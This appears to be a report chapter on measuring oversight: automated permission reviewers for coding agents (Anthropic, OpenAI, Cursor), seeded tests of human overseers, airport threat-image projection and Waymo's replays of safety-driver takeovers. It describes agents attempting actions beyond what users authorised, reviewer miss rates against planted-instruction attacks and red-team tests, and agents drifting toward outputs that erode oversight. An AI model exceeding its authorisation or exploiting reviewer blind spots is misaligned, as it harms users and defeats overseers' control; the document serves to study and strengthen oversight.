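Anthropic calls automated review "auto mode". Actions that it classifies as low-risk run without review, and a model checks the others in two stages. The first stage quickly allows or blocks an action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons more carefully and often allows it. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

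In March Anthropic tested this process on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user had authorised.

| Process | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces the number of ordinary actions blocked from 850 to 40 but raises the share of unauthorised actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. By the signal detection formulas, sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage distinguishes the two kinds of action better. It also requires stronger evidence to block an action, with *c* rising from about −0.1 to 0.8. The sensitivity and *c* values are rough because the hits and false alarms come from different sets of actions.

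The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any actions that nobody noticed, so the 17% can't be compared directly with the testers' 86% miss rate.

Anthropic wrote that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It made automated review the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it missed 11% of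 the dangerous commands in the tester study.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found high miss rates in three companies' automated reviewers. These rates fell sharply when requests stated exactly what the agent was allowed to change.

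Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test the reviewer against artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to mislead Claude models through content they read succeeded in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. The lack of successful attacks in auto mode is therefore mostly due to the models' own resistance, and is little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

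### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited file access and no network access. When Codex wants to act outside the sandbox, it normally has to ask the user. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent decides instead, based on the user's request, the security policy and the likely consequences.

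Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720, approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, a difference OpenAI summarises as roughly 200 times fewer stops.

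The same seven rejections can produce very different percentages, depending on which actions are counted. Auto-review approved 99% of the actions it checked, but OpenAI also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, which includes actions inside the sandbox that Auto-review never checked. Both figures measure convenience, not safety. If the 1% that Auto-review rejects is close to the true share of dangerous requests, the figures also support the view that a careful user would approve almost everything.

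OpenAI measured how often Auto-review approved requests that users had already approved. It treated a high rate as good because it meant Auto-review was not getting in the way. But Trębacz and colleagues also say that users approve commands without understanding them, because of fatigue or lack of expertise. If Auto-review approved a dangerous command that a tired user had approved, the mistake would raise the score. The agreement rate between content reviewers and their auditors has the same weakness.

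OpenAI tested safety mostly on artificial cases, because dangerous actions are too rare in its internal use. Auto-review rejected 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. The second figure covers three kinds of attack, and falls to 90.2% when other kinds, such as destructive deletions, are included. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they were not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but it means OpenAI's judgement of what is serious affects the score.

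OpenAI did not test people on the same cases, so these results don't show whether Auto-review catches more than a user would. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers misled it, and it is not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

### Replacing the person changes the figures

When a model answers permission prompts in place of users, most of the refusals users would have made are no longer recorded. If OpenAI's users had approved 97% of the 720 requests, the rate for Claude Code's users, they would have refused about 22. Auto-review refused seven. The counts alone don't show whether the other 15 or so refusals would have been false alarms, would have stopped dangerous actions that only a person would catch, or would have meant that the user wanted something done differently.

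The block rate now depends on a model that the developer tunes. If Anthropic removed the second stage of its reviewer, Claude Code would block about 20 times as many ordinary actions, although the agent would be just as safe as before. The hit rate and false-alarm rate in the earlier formula for *R* are now those of the developer's model. A developer can change both for every user with one update, whereas a company that coaches its safety drivers has to persuade each of them.

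Developers have commercial reasons to prefer fewer blocks. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes, and OpenAI says that waiting for approval halts work every few minutes. Neither company appears to have tuned its reviewer to make a safety figure look better. Anthropic published both the fall in blocked actions and the rise in missed ones, which a company trying to hide the trade-off would not have done.

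Block rates from different companies are not comparable either. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and OpenAI both call their reviewer Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, compared with 1% at OpenAI. Each company decides which actions need checking and what its reviewer should allow, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that Cursor's agent is four times as dangerous.

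Developers also decide what counts as a correct answer. When Cursor changed its policy on which behaviour the reviewer should recognise, it had to relabel its test cases. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable, as is also true when a platform gives its labellers new instructions.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that users' only alternative to approving actions themselves is often an automated reviewer they have little or no control over.

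An automated reviewer is easier to test than a person. It doesn't get tired, and a developer can run every new version on the same set of actions to measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate before releasing it. If the developer published both rates, along with the version number and the test set, outsiders would learn far more than they did from users' approval rate.

A few prompts still reach people. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. These prompts should be easier to take seriously, because they are rarer and more likely to concern something dangerous. Yan's experiment gives only limited support for this. In another group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants denied 54% of those seven, no more than the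 people who answered all 18 prompts. But neither group had enough prompts to cause much fatigue.

Written assurances have to change as well. Anthropic now limits the sentence about human approval in its security documentation to Manual mode, so it no longer describes the default behavior. A company that still promises in its compliance documents that a person approves every sensitive action could break that promise just by installing an update. Anthropic said it would notify the administrators of its largest customers before changing their default.

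Automated review may also make future reviewers harder to test. Some of Anthropic's 52 real cases existed only because an employee had read a prompt and refused it. As fewer people answer prompts, developers will have fewer refusals to learn from and will depend more on artificial cases and on problems noticed after they cause damage.

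## Testing and protecting overseers

Organisations can test human overseers, as well as automated reviewers, with artificial errors. In a seeded test, an organisation places a known error in an overseer's normal work and records whether the overseer intervenes. These tests measure the hit rate, the share of errors that overseers catch, which cannot be calculated from a count of interventions alone.

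### How a seeded test works

Suppose a company wants to know how well its employees check a coding agent's permission prompts. Its testers write dangerous commands that the agent could plausibly propose, such as one that appears to clear temporary files but deletes a customer database. These test commands should be about as hard to spot as real errors, so the testers base them on past incidents where they can.

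The software shows each seed in place of an ordinary prompt, at a random time and without warning. Employees may know that the company runs such tests, but not which prompts are tests. As in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the command never runs, whatever the employee answers. The software records the answer and then reveals the test, so that nobody investigates a threat that isn't real.

The company then publishes the hit rate, *h*, beside the intervention count. Readers who also know how many real errors the overseers caught can estimate how many they missed:

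missed errors = caught errors × (1 − h) / h

For the worked example with 10,000 situations, this gives the following.

| Scenario | Interventions | Real errors caught | Hit rate on seeds | Estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | about 140 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| Overseer coached to intervene less | about 70 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| System errs half as often | about 95 | 45 | 90% | 5 |

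The company has to leave the seeds out of its intervention count. Otherwise, if it planted 100 and the original overseer caught 90, the count would rise from about 140 to 230.

Publishing a hit rate can also encourage overseers to catch more seeds by intervening more often. By the signal detection formulas, the original overseer could raise the hit rate from 90% to 97% this way without getting better at recognising errors, but would then intervene about 335 times. The company should therefore also measure the false-alarm rate, using actions it knows to be correct.

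### Threat Image Projection at airports

Many airports use seeded tests to check the people who screen baggage. With Threat Image Projection (TIP), the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without it, and if not, staff inspect the bag.

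Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to add a projection to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners.

Screeners who caught more projections also did better in the covert tests, so TIP measures something relevant to finding real weapons. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Starting from the average 79% chance of passing, that means a chance of about 85%.

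But the hit rate on projections overstates how many threats screeners find. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the projections. If an airport believed its hit rate was 90% when it was really 79%, it would estimate 10 missed threats for every 90 caught, when the true number was about 24.

The average TIP hit rate also rose over the four years, to about 90%. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. They also lacked usable data on false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Some of the rise could therefore come from screeners flagging bags more readily. Airports that project images of whole bags can include harmless ones to measure the false-alarm rate.

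### How many seeds are enough

To estimate a hit rate *h* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about this many seeds:

n = 1.96² · h(1 − h) / m²

| Expected hit rate | Seeds for a margin of 5 points | Seeds for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 140 | about 865 |
| 75% | about 290 | about 1,800 |
| 50% | about 385 | about 2,400 |

An organisation that doesn't know what to expect should plan for 50%, which requires the most seeds.

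Comparing hit rates between two periods takes more seeds. An organisation needs about 1,770 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. A small programme can still catch the most harmful kind of coaching, because about 30 seeds in each period are enough to detect a fall to 60%, the hit rate of the coached overseer.

These numbers assume that the answers are independent. If one employee answers all 140 seeds, the result describes that employee and not the team. To estimate a team's average, it is better to give many people a few seeds each.

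Judging individuals is harder. A user who answers 50 prompts a day, 1% of them seeds, would take more than a year of working days to answer 140 seeds. Screeners see far more seeds, an average of 345 every six months, but their hit rates are so similar that ranking them takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues assess such rankings by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They cite advice that tests with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9.

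In the first six months, each screener had to see 93 projections for a reliability of 0.7 and 357 for 0.9. By the last six months, as hit rates clustered near the maximum, these numbers had risen to 189 and 728. No screener saw 728, and 82% saw too few even for a reliability of 0.8. Yet some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, and EU rules require extra training for those below a threshold. Unnecessary training does little harm, but taking away someone's bonus or job is harder to justify when the scores are so uncertain.

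### Known-answer items in content review

A platform can test content reviewers by adding posts to their queue for which experts have already determined the correct decision. The platform does not act on the reviewers' decisions about these posts, so a mistake cannot put a harmful post online or remove a user's harmless one.

Testing reviewers on posts with known answers would reveal much more than an accuracy score. In an earlier example, reviewers agreed with a perfect auditor on 92% of 1,000 posts but missed half of the 100 that broke the rules. If the platform gave them 385 known violations and 385 known harmless posts, they would catch about 193 violations and wrongly remove about 13 harmless posts. Their hit rate would be 50%, with a margin of error of five percentage points. A weekly audit of 55 random decisions would include only five or six violations, far too few to measure the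 hit rate.

Published results from tests of human moderators are hard to find. Developers who use a language model to measure prevalence check it against a set of settled examples, but this tests the model rather than human moderators. ICO's *Human review*, the UK data protection regulator's audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping", where an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information, as an option for testing people who review automated decisions. The guidance suggests this method but isn't evidence that it works.

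Experts may disagree about how to judge a post, as Gray and his auditor did about the image of a baby with a foot on its chest. Baggage screening mostly avoids this problem because a bag either contains a gun or it doesn't. To settle the correct answers for test posts, a platform can have two experts judge each post independently and discard the posts on which they disagree. But this leaves mostly easy posts, so the hit rate will overstate how well moderators handle the doubtful cases where instructions matter most.

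### Recognisable seeds, coaching and easy seeds

Overseers can learn to recognise seeds. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners at one airport considered about a third of TIP images unrealistic. The airport they studied themselves had two image libraries, each with about 1,000 images and four views of every object. A typical screener saw about 690 projections a year, enough to see each object more than once. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so some could stay in use for up to a decade.

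Rotating the seeds helps. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, starting with those that screeners nearly always detect. However, removing easy seeds lowers the hit rate and adding them raises it, even if the screeners are as good as before. An organisation can keep its figures comparable by using old and new seeds together for a while and reporting the hit rate for each. If overseers catch 92% of the old seeds but only 80% of the new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones, unless the new ones are harder.

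Managers might also coach overseers on the seeds or warn them that a test is coming. This is harder when an outside organisation creates the seeds. In the UK, the defence and security company QinetiQ creates and manages the threat images for cabin baggage screening, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. An airport manager who hasn't seen the images can't teach staff to recognise them.

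Evidence from the United States suggests that it matters who runs a test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at most American airports, ran covert tests with people posing as passengers. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated the TSA's results probably overstated how well screeners performed. The TSA was still looking for the reason, so this does not establish that anyone had coached the screeners. GAO later recommended that the TSA examine what affects the "covertness and consistency" of tests by its officials at airports, according to the security news site HSToday.

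Organisations also have to report the results of every site. GAO (2016) found that airports had not sent all their TIP results to the TSA's national database, because their software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically. Such technical gaps would still make a national average misleading if the missing airports performed unusually well or badly.

Outsiders can still write seeded errors that are easy to catch. Blind double review avoids this problem by using real errors. Two overseers check the same work without seeing each other's answers. If the second overseer finds 75 errors and the first found 60 of them, the first overseer's hit rate is about 80%.

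This estimate is too high when both people miss the same errors. If neither can recognise 20 out of 100 errors, and each catches 90% of the rest, the method would give a hit rate of 90%, although each person catches only 72 of the 100. The overestimate can also be small. In Anthropic's study, comparing the testers with the automated reviewer in this way would have put the testers' hit rate at 14.6%, when it was 13.6%.

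### Dangerous driving that the safety driver did not correct

A company can't safely plant faults in a car on a public road. In its guidance on test drivers, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, advises companies to introduce faults only in training, on closed courses or in simulators (AVSC, 2019). These tests can show that a driver reacts too slowly, but a driver who expects a fault on a test track will be more alert than one on an ordinary shift.

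In *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)*, Koopman called disengagements "exactly the wrong metric" because the danger comes from failing to disengage when necessary. He proposed looking for cases where the car did something dangerous and the driver did not respond correctly, and he considered their frequency the most important number.

Companies would also count broken traffic rules, such as running a stop sign, entering a bike lane without good reason or making a pedestrian back off, even if nobody was hurt. They would count near misses too, using a definition that depends on the situation. For example, passing two feet from a cyclist might be acceptable at walking pace but not at high speed.

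This proposal would change the incentives for drivers. In the earlier example, telling drivers to take over only to prevent a crash reduced takeovers from about 140 to 27 but raised the number of errors they left uncorrected from 10 to 83. A company that published the number of uncorrected errors would look worse for giving that instruction. Starsky's driver would also have worsened the company's figure by leaving self-driving mode on through faults on empty roads.

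The company still has to find the uncorrected errors. It could search its recordings for crossed stop lines and narrow gaps, but if the car failed to detect a cyclist, a search based on what the car detected would miss the cyclist too. A separate camera or better software would help. The company could also lower its count by defining near misses narrowly, so it should publish its definition.

Koopman wanted companies to keep more detailed measurements for their own use. They would track how attentive drivers were throughout a shift and whether they made the right manoeuvre when taking over. A driver who swerves into the next lane without checking the blind spot may avoid a crash only by luck. Companies would also record every time a driver tried to take over and the car did not respond.

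Koopman and Osyk (2019) had already described the reasoning behind this approach in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Part of the rate of failures that affect other road users is the missed-error rate, *e*·(1 − *h*), which is the rate at which the system fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with it. They argue that a company should show that its drivers are alert and can handle failures, and that the kind and frequency of the failures suit human supervision. Because people become worse supervisors as failures become rarer, evidence from an early prototype may not hold for a later version.

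### Rules that protect interventions

Measuring missed errors does little good if overseers still fear the consequences of intervening. Templeton wrote on 4brad that companies should tell safety drivers to disengage if "anything seems at all scary", and that nobody should penalise them for caution. A company can follow this rule and still discuss unnecessary takeovers with its drivers, as long as the number of takeovers doesn't affect their pay, shifts or promotions.

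In its guidance, AVSC says companies should encourage test drivers to report safety concerns openly and should document every unplanned takeover. This is useful, but encouraging drivers to speak up protects them less than promising not to punish them for taking over.

People whose bonus depends on miles per disengagement should not supervise safety drivers or decide which takeovers to count. Likewise, auditors should not work for the contractor whose accuracy score they determine. Keeping oversight independent is hardest with AI agents, because the person who approves an action usually also wants the work finished. For high-stakes actions, a company can require a second approval from someone with no stake in the deadline.

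#### Shifts and breaks

AVSC recommends a 15-minute break for every two hours of self-driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the software. It also wants companies to set written limits on daily hours. It acknowledges there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers and points to the rules for pilots, truck drivers and railway workers, which allow eight to 12 hours of work.

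Two hours is long compared with the limits for other monitoring jobs. According to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after 10 minutes. Their hit rate fell by 2% and then declined faster. Koopman suggested that people supervising a self-driving car may need shifts of only 30 minutes, and asked whether companies had data to justify two hours.

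The 20-minute limit for bag screeners may not suit people watching a car, because screening bags is more intense. But the limits for pilots and truck drivers are no better a guide, because having to steer constantly reminds a truck driver to pay attention. Companies could find a suitable limit by comparing uncorrected errors early and late in a shift.

#### Monitoring and two-person crews

Driver monitoring might have prevented the Tempe crash. Shorter shifts would not have, because the crash happened 19 minutes after the car began driving itself. AVSC recommends a system that records the driver's state and sounds a warning, for example when the driver looks away from the road. If a company's system gives no live warnings, someone should review the recordings regularly, which Uber's supervisors rarely did.

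AVSC also recommends having two people in the car during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety. Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* adds another reason from a 2019 standard, which is that two people can keep each other attentive. This help matters more as the software improves, because it is harder to stay attentive when failures are rare. AVSC recognises that a company loses this help if it removes the second person at that point, and suggests that driver monitoring may then become more important.

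#### What the standard leaves out

That 2019 standard was an edition of J3018, published by the engineering organisation SAE International. The next edition, SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), incorporated AVSC's guidance. It covers drivers' training, workload and monitoring, but not how companies should collect and keep data on drivers' performance.

Koopman's *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends that every company testing on public roads follow the standard, but calls it "a bit light" on measuring whether drivers reduce the risk. The standard seems to rest on the assumption that training is enough. A company could therefore comply fully without knowing what share of the vehicle's errors its drivers catch.

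### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

A break can restore an overseer's attention, but not a skill they have stopped practising. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation takes over the routine work that maintains people's skills, then leaves those people to handle the rare cases it can't. For example, a programmer who mostly approves an agent's code may gradually get worse at recognising bad code.

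They also describe a feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents using signals such as users' approvals. Tired users are more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training could lead agents to produce more of these, which users would then examine even less. The approval rate would rise even though the agent was no safer and nobody had intended to weaken oversight.

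The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that does not measure either effect in people who oversee agents. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out. A company could test for lost skill by giving the same seeds to new and long-serving overseers, though overseers who do well may be more likely to stay in the job, which could hide a loss.

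They propose many remedies and call for research to evaluate them. Some already have evidence from other work.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors in an agent's output | At one airport, seeded tests predicted who would do well in covert tests |
| Enforce breaks | A half-hour break fully restored detection in Mackworth's laboratory test |
| Alternate between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Earlier research on monitoring automated systems, not AI agents |
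| Have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Earlier research on AI-assisted decisions, not long sessions with agents |
| Track whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise | None yet, a new proposal |
| Check whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | None yet, a new proposal |
| Separate overseers from those who benefit, and stop rewarding volume | Supported by arguments about incentives, without a trial on agent oversight |

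The airport evidence supports using planted errors to measure oversight, but it does not show that they improve it, because familiarity with the images could explain the rise in hit rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is enough reason for a break but is too weak as evidence to justify discipline, since even someone who catches 90% of planted errors will miss at least two out of 10 about a quarter of the time.

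Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data to judge performance. They also warn about Goodhart's law. If a company treats quick approvals as a sign of inattention, for example, employees can leave each prompt open for a minute and then approve it without reading it.

Some remedies may be unpopular even if they work. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that discourage them from relying too much on AI, so a developer that competes for users has a reason to leave such features out. An employer can require them anyway, and can test whether they are worth the annoyance by randomly assigning employees to work with or without them. The employer would need about 900 seeds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 80% to 85%.

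## Figures and outside checks that do not rely on the overseer

A company can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its overseers catch. It can also simulate what would have happened if the overseer had not intervened in each case, a method called counterfactual replay. For a self-driving car, this gives a figure that hardly depends on when the safety driver chooses to take over.

### Waymo's replays of takeovers

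*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports the results of such replays for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020.

In one of the paper's examples, a car slows down for a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. The replay starts from the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the self-driving software on the recorded sensor data and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. Waymo used the software version in the car at the time, because its engineers had learned from these same takeovers when they wrote later versions.

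The simulation then checks whether the car would have overlapped with anyone else's position. It first assumes that everyone else moved as they did on the road. In the example, the software would have slowed down a lot before continuing. In reality, the driver behind did not brake, because the takeover had made braking unnecessary, so the two cars overlap in the simulation. But that driver would probably have braked if the car ahead had slowed. When there is an overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other person's recorded path with a model of how people react to avoid a collision, calibrated on real crashes and near misses.

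The result can depend on the reaction time in the model. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 17 metres apart, and brake equally hard. The car behind stops in time if its driver reacts within about 1.2 seconds, so a model with a reaction time of 1.0 seconds predicts no contact and one with 1.5 seconds predicts a collision. Waymo's published results use models that give a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that differences between drivers can decide whether a simulated contact occurs, and they call the simulations informative but not definitive. A company could instead simulate many reaction times and report the probability of contact.

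The replays predicted no contact after more than 99.9% of takeovers, but predicted contact after 27 that had ended safely. The cars also had 20 real contacts, one of them in a car without a safety driver. In two of these, the replay predicted a worse collision than the one that happened, so Waymo classed both by their simulated outcomes.

| Expected severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
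| Possible injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Five of the eight most serious outcomes were simulated, so a record of real crashes alone would have made the software look much safer than it was. The cars had 19 contacts in 6.1 million miles with safety drivers, or one every 321,000 miles. According to the replays, they would have had 46 without the drivers, or one every 133,000 miles.

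This means the safety drivers prevented 59% of the 46 contacts. That percentage is not a fair measure of their attention, because in at least 13 of the 19 real contacts another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, which a safety driver can do little about. The total also doesn't measure how often the software was at fault, because nearly all the events involved a mistake by another road user, such as a truck that failed to stop at a stop sign.

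### Why waiting no longer improves the figure

Suppose a car would hit something in a share *q* of situations if nobody intervened, and the safety driver prevents a share *h* of these collisions. The real collisions make up *q*·(1 − *h*) of all situations, and the simulated ones *q·h*. The published total is:

q·(1 − h) + q·h = q

The driver's hit rate does not affect the replay total. Unnecessary takeovers add nothing to it, because replay shows that the car would not have crashed. In the earlier example, 20 of the software's errors would have led to a crash, and replay gives that total under both instructions.

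| Instruction | Takeovers | Simulated crashes | Real crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over at any concern | about 140 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Take over only to prevent a crash | 27 | 17 | 3 | 20 |

A company can no longer improve its figure by telling drivers to wait before taking over, because waiting only replaces a simulated crash with a real one. Companies with cautious drivers, as Apple had, also stop looking worse for that caution.

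The formula assumes a perfect simulation. If the simulation missed a fifth of the crashes that drivers had prevented, the totals would be 16.4 for the cautious company and 16.6 for the other. The error would slightly reward intervening, which is the safer direction for it to run. But early takeovers are harder to replay because the simulation has to cover more time before the danger is over. Schwall and colleagues consider people's reactions predictable over a few seconds but difficult to model over longer periods.

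Replay also gives the company a new way to influence the figure without coaching the drivers, because engineers can assume that other road users react quickly. Waymo's models of other road users are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check that assumption. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that check whether the simulation represents Waymo's own car accurately, but such tests reveal little about how other road users behave.

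A better test would start replays at random moments when nobody took over. The company already knows what happened next, so it can count how often the simulation was right. Contacts are rare, so the test would mostly reveal errors in predicted positions and distances, which are still useful to know.

### A pedestrian missed by one inch

Koopman's objection about the pedestrian missed by one inch applies to these figures. He accepted that a company could leave out a takeover if the car would have passed 10 to 20 feet away, but a count of contacts also leaves out the one-inch miss. Waymo looks for near misses in its replays too, but the 2020 paper lists only contacts.

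The objection is even stronger because simulations are imprecise. Suppose the errors in predicted distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm.

| Predicted distance from the pedestrian | Chance that the car would have hit them |
|---|---|
| 2.5 cm (one inch) | 47% |
| 30 cm | 16% |
| 60 cm | 2% |
| 3 m (about 10 feet) | practically zero |

A hundred takeovers, each with a predicted miss of one inch, would add nothing to the count of contacts, even though about 47 of those pedestrians would have been hit without the takeovers.

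Companies can answer the objection by publishing near misses grouped by distance. Two companies might both have five predicted contacts per million miles, while one has 40 predicted misses of less than half a metre and the other has four. The contact count alone would rank them equally. Companies also have to group the misses by speed, since passing half a metre from someone at walking pace is normal in a car park.

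Drivers would still gain nothing by waiting, as long as the company measures real distances the same way. The same near miss would appear in the recording if the driver let the car pass within an inch of someone, and in the replay if the driver took over. But a company that reported only the replays would again reward drivers for doing nothing. A regulator would also have to set the distance groups, because a company could choose boundaries that leave its worst cases in a harmless-looking group.

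### Crashes per mile

Waymo now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so it can report outcomes directly. According to Waymo, its driverless cars had travelled about 271 million miles in five areas by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed (357 fewer).

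These numbers imply that human drivers would have had about 58 of the most serious crashes, compared with about three for Waymo. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance. Airbag crashes were more common, with about 78 for Waymo and an expected 435 or so for human drivers, so the range for that reduction is narrower, at 78% to 86%.

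Outcome figures are harder to influence than takeover counts. Airbag deployment is unambiguous, and after a serious crash the police, the other driver and the insurers have their own records. Waymo also updates its figures in line with the federal regulator's crash-reporting schedule.

A company can still choose where it drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the areas where it operates partly addresses this problem, but the result doesn't apply to roads Waymo avoids.

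The main disadvantage of outcome figures is that they take a long time to collect. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would drive a million miles without one about 20% of the time, so a start-up whose cars have done the same has not yet shown that they are any better. It would need almost two million miles without an airbag crash, and by then it would probably have changed the software several times.

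In 2019 Waymo's supervised cars had two real airbag crashes. Adding the simulated crashes from replay brings the total to seven, or one every 870,000 miles. Waymo's driverless cars now have one airbag crash about every 3.5 million miles. The comparison is rough because the cities, roads and software differ, but the gap is too large to be chance alone.

#### Remote assistance

When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, for example behind a double-parked truck, it can request help from a remote human assistant. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had to assist its driverless cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

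A self-driving car's crashes per mile depend partly on help from remote assistants. If an assistant stops a car from driving into a flooded street, the car's record looks safer even though a person prevented the crash. If the company then gives each assistant twice as many cars to look after, the assistants' answers may become slower or more careless long before enough crashes happen for anyone to notice.

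Companies should publish the number of requests for help per thousand miles and the number of cars per assistant. The request rate alone would be misleading, because a company could lower it by raising the threshold at which the car asks for help, much as a coding agent can be set to send fewer permission prompts. Blind double review of a sample of requests would show how good the assistants' answers are.

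### What outsiders need to see

Everything so far relies on the company to run the simulations and report the results honestly. Outsiders can check this, but what they can find depends on what the company lets them see.

| What the outsider sees | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished report | Figures that contradict each other | Anything the company left out throughout |
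| Raw logs | Unreported takeovers, approvals within half a second, fewer interventions late in a shift | Why overseers behaved this way |
| Written instructions and targets | A target for patients' length of stay, a rule for doubtful images | Unwritten pressure |
| The overseers | Praise for waiting, fear of discipline | How common the problem is |

Reporters learned about naviHealth's 1% target from internal documents, and former employees then explained what happened to people who missed it. An auditor at Starsky would have found nothing in written instructions, since nobody had told the driver to leave self-driving mode on, and would have had to ride in the truck or talk to the driver. The Tesla trainer who called a late reaction "perfect" also left no written rule.

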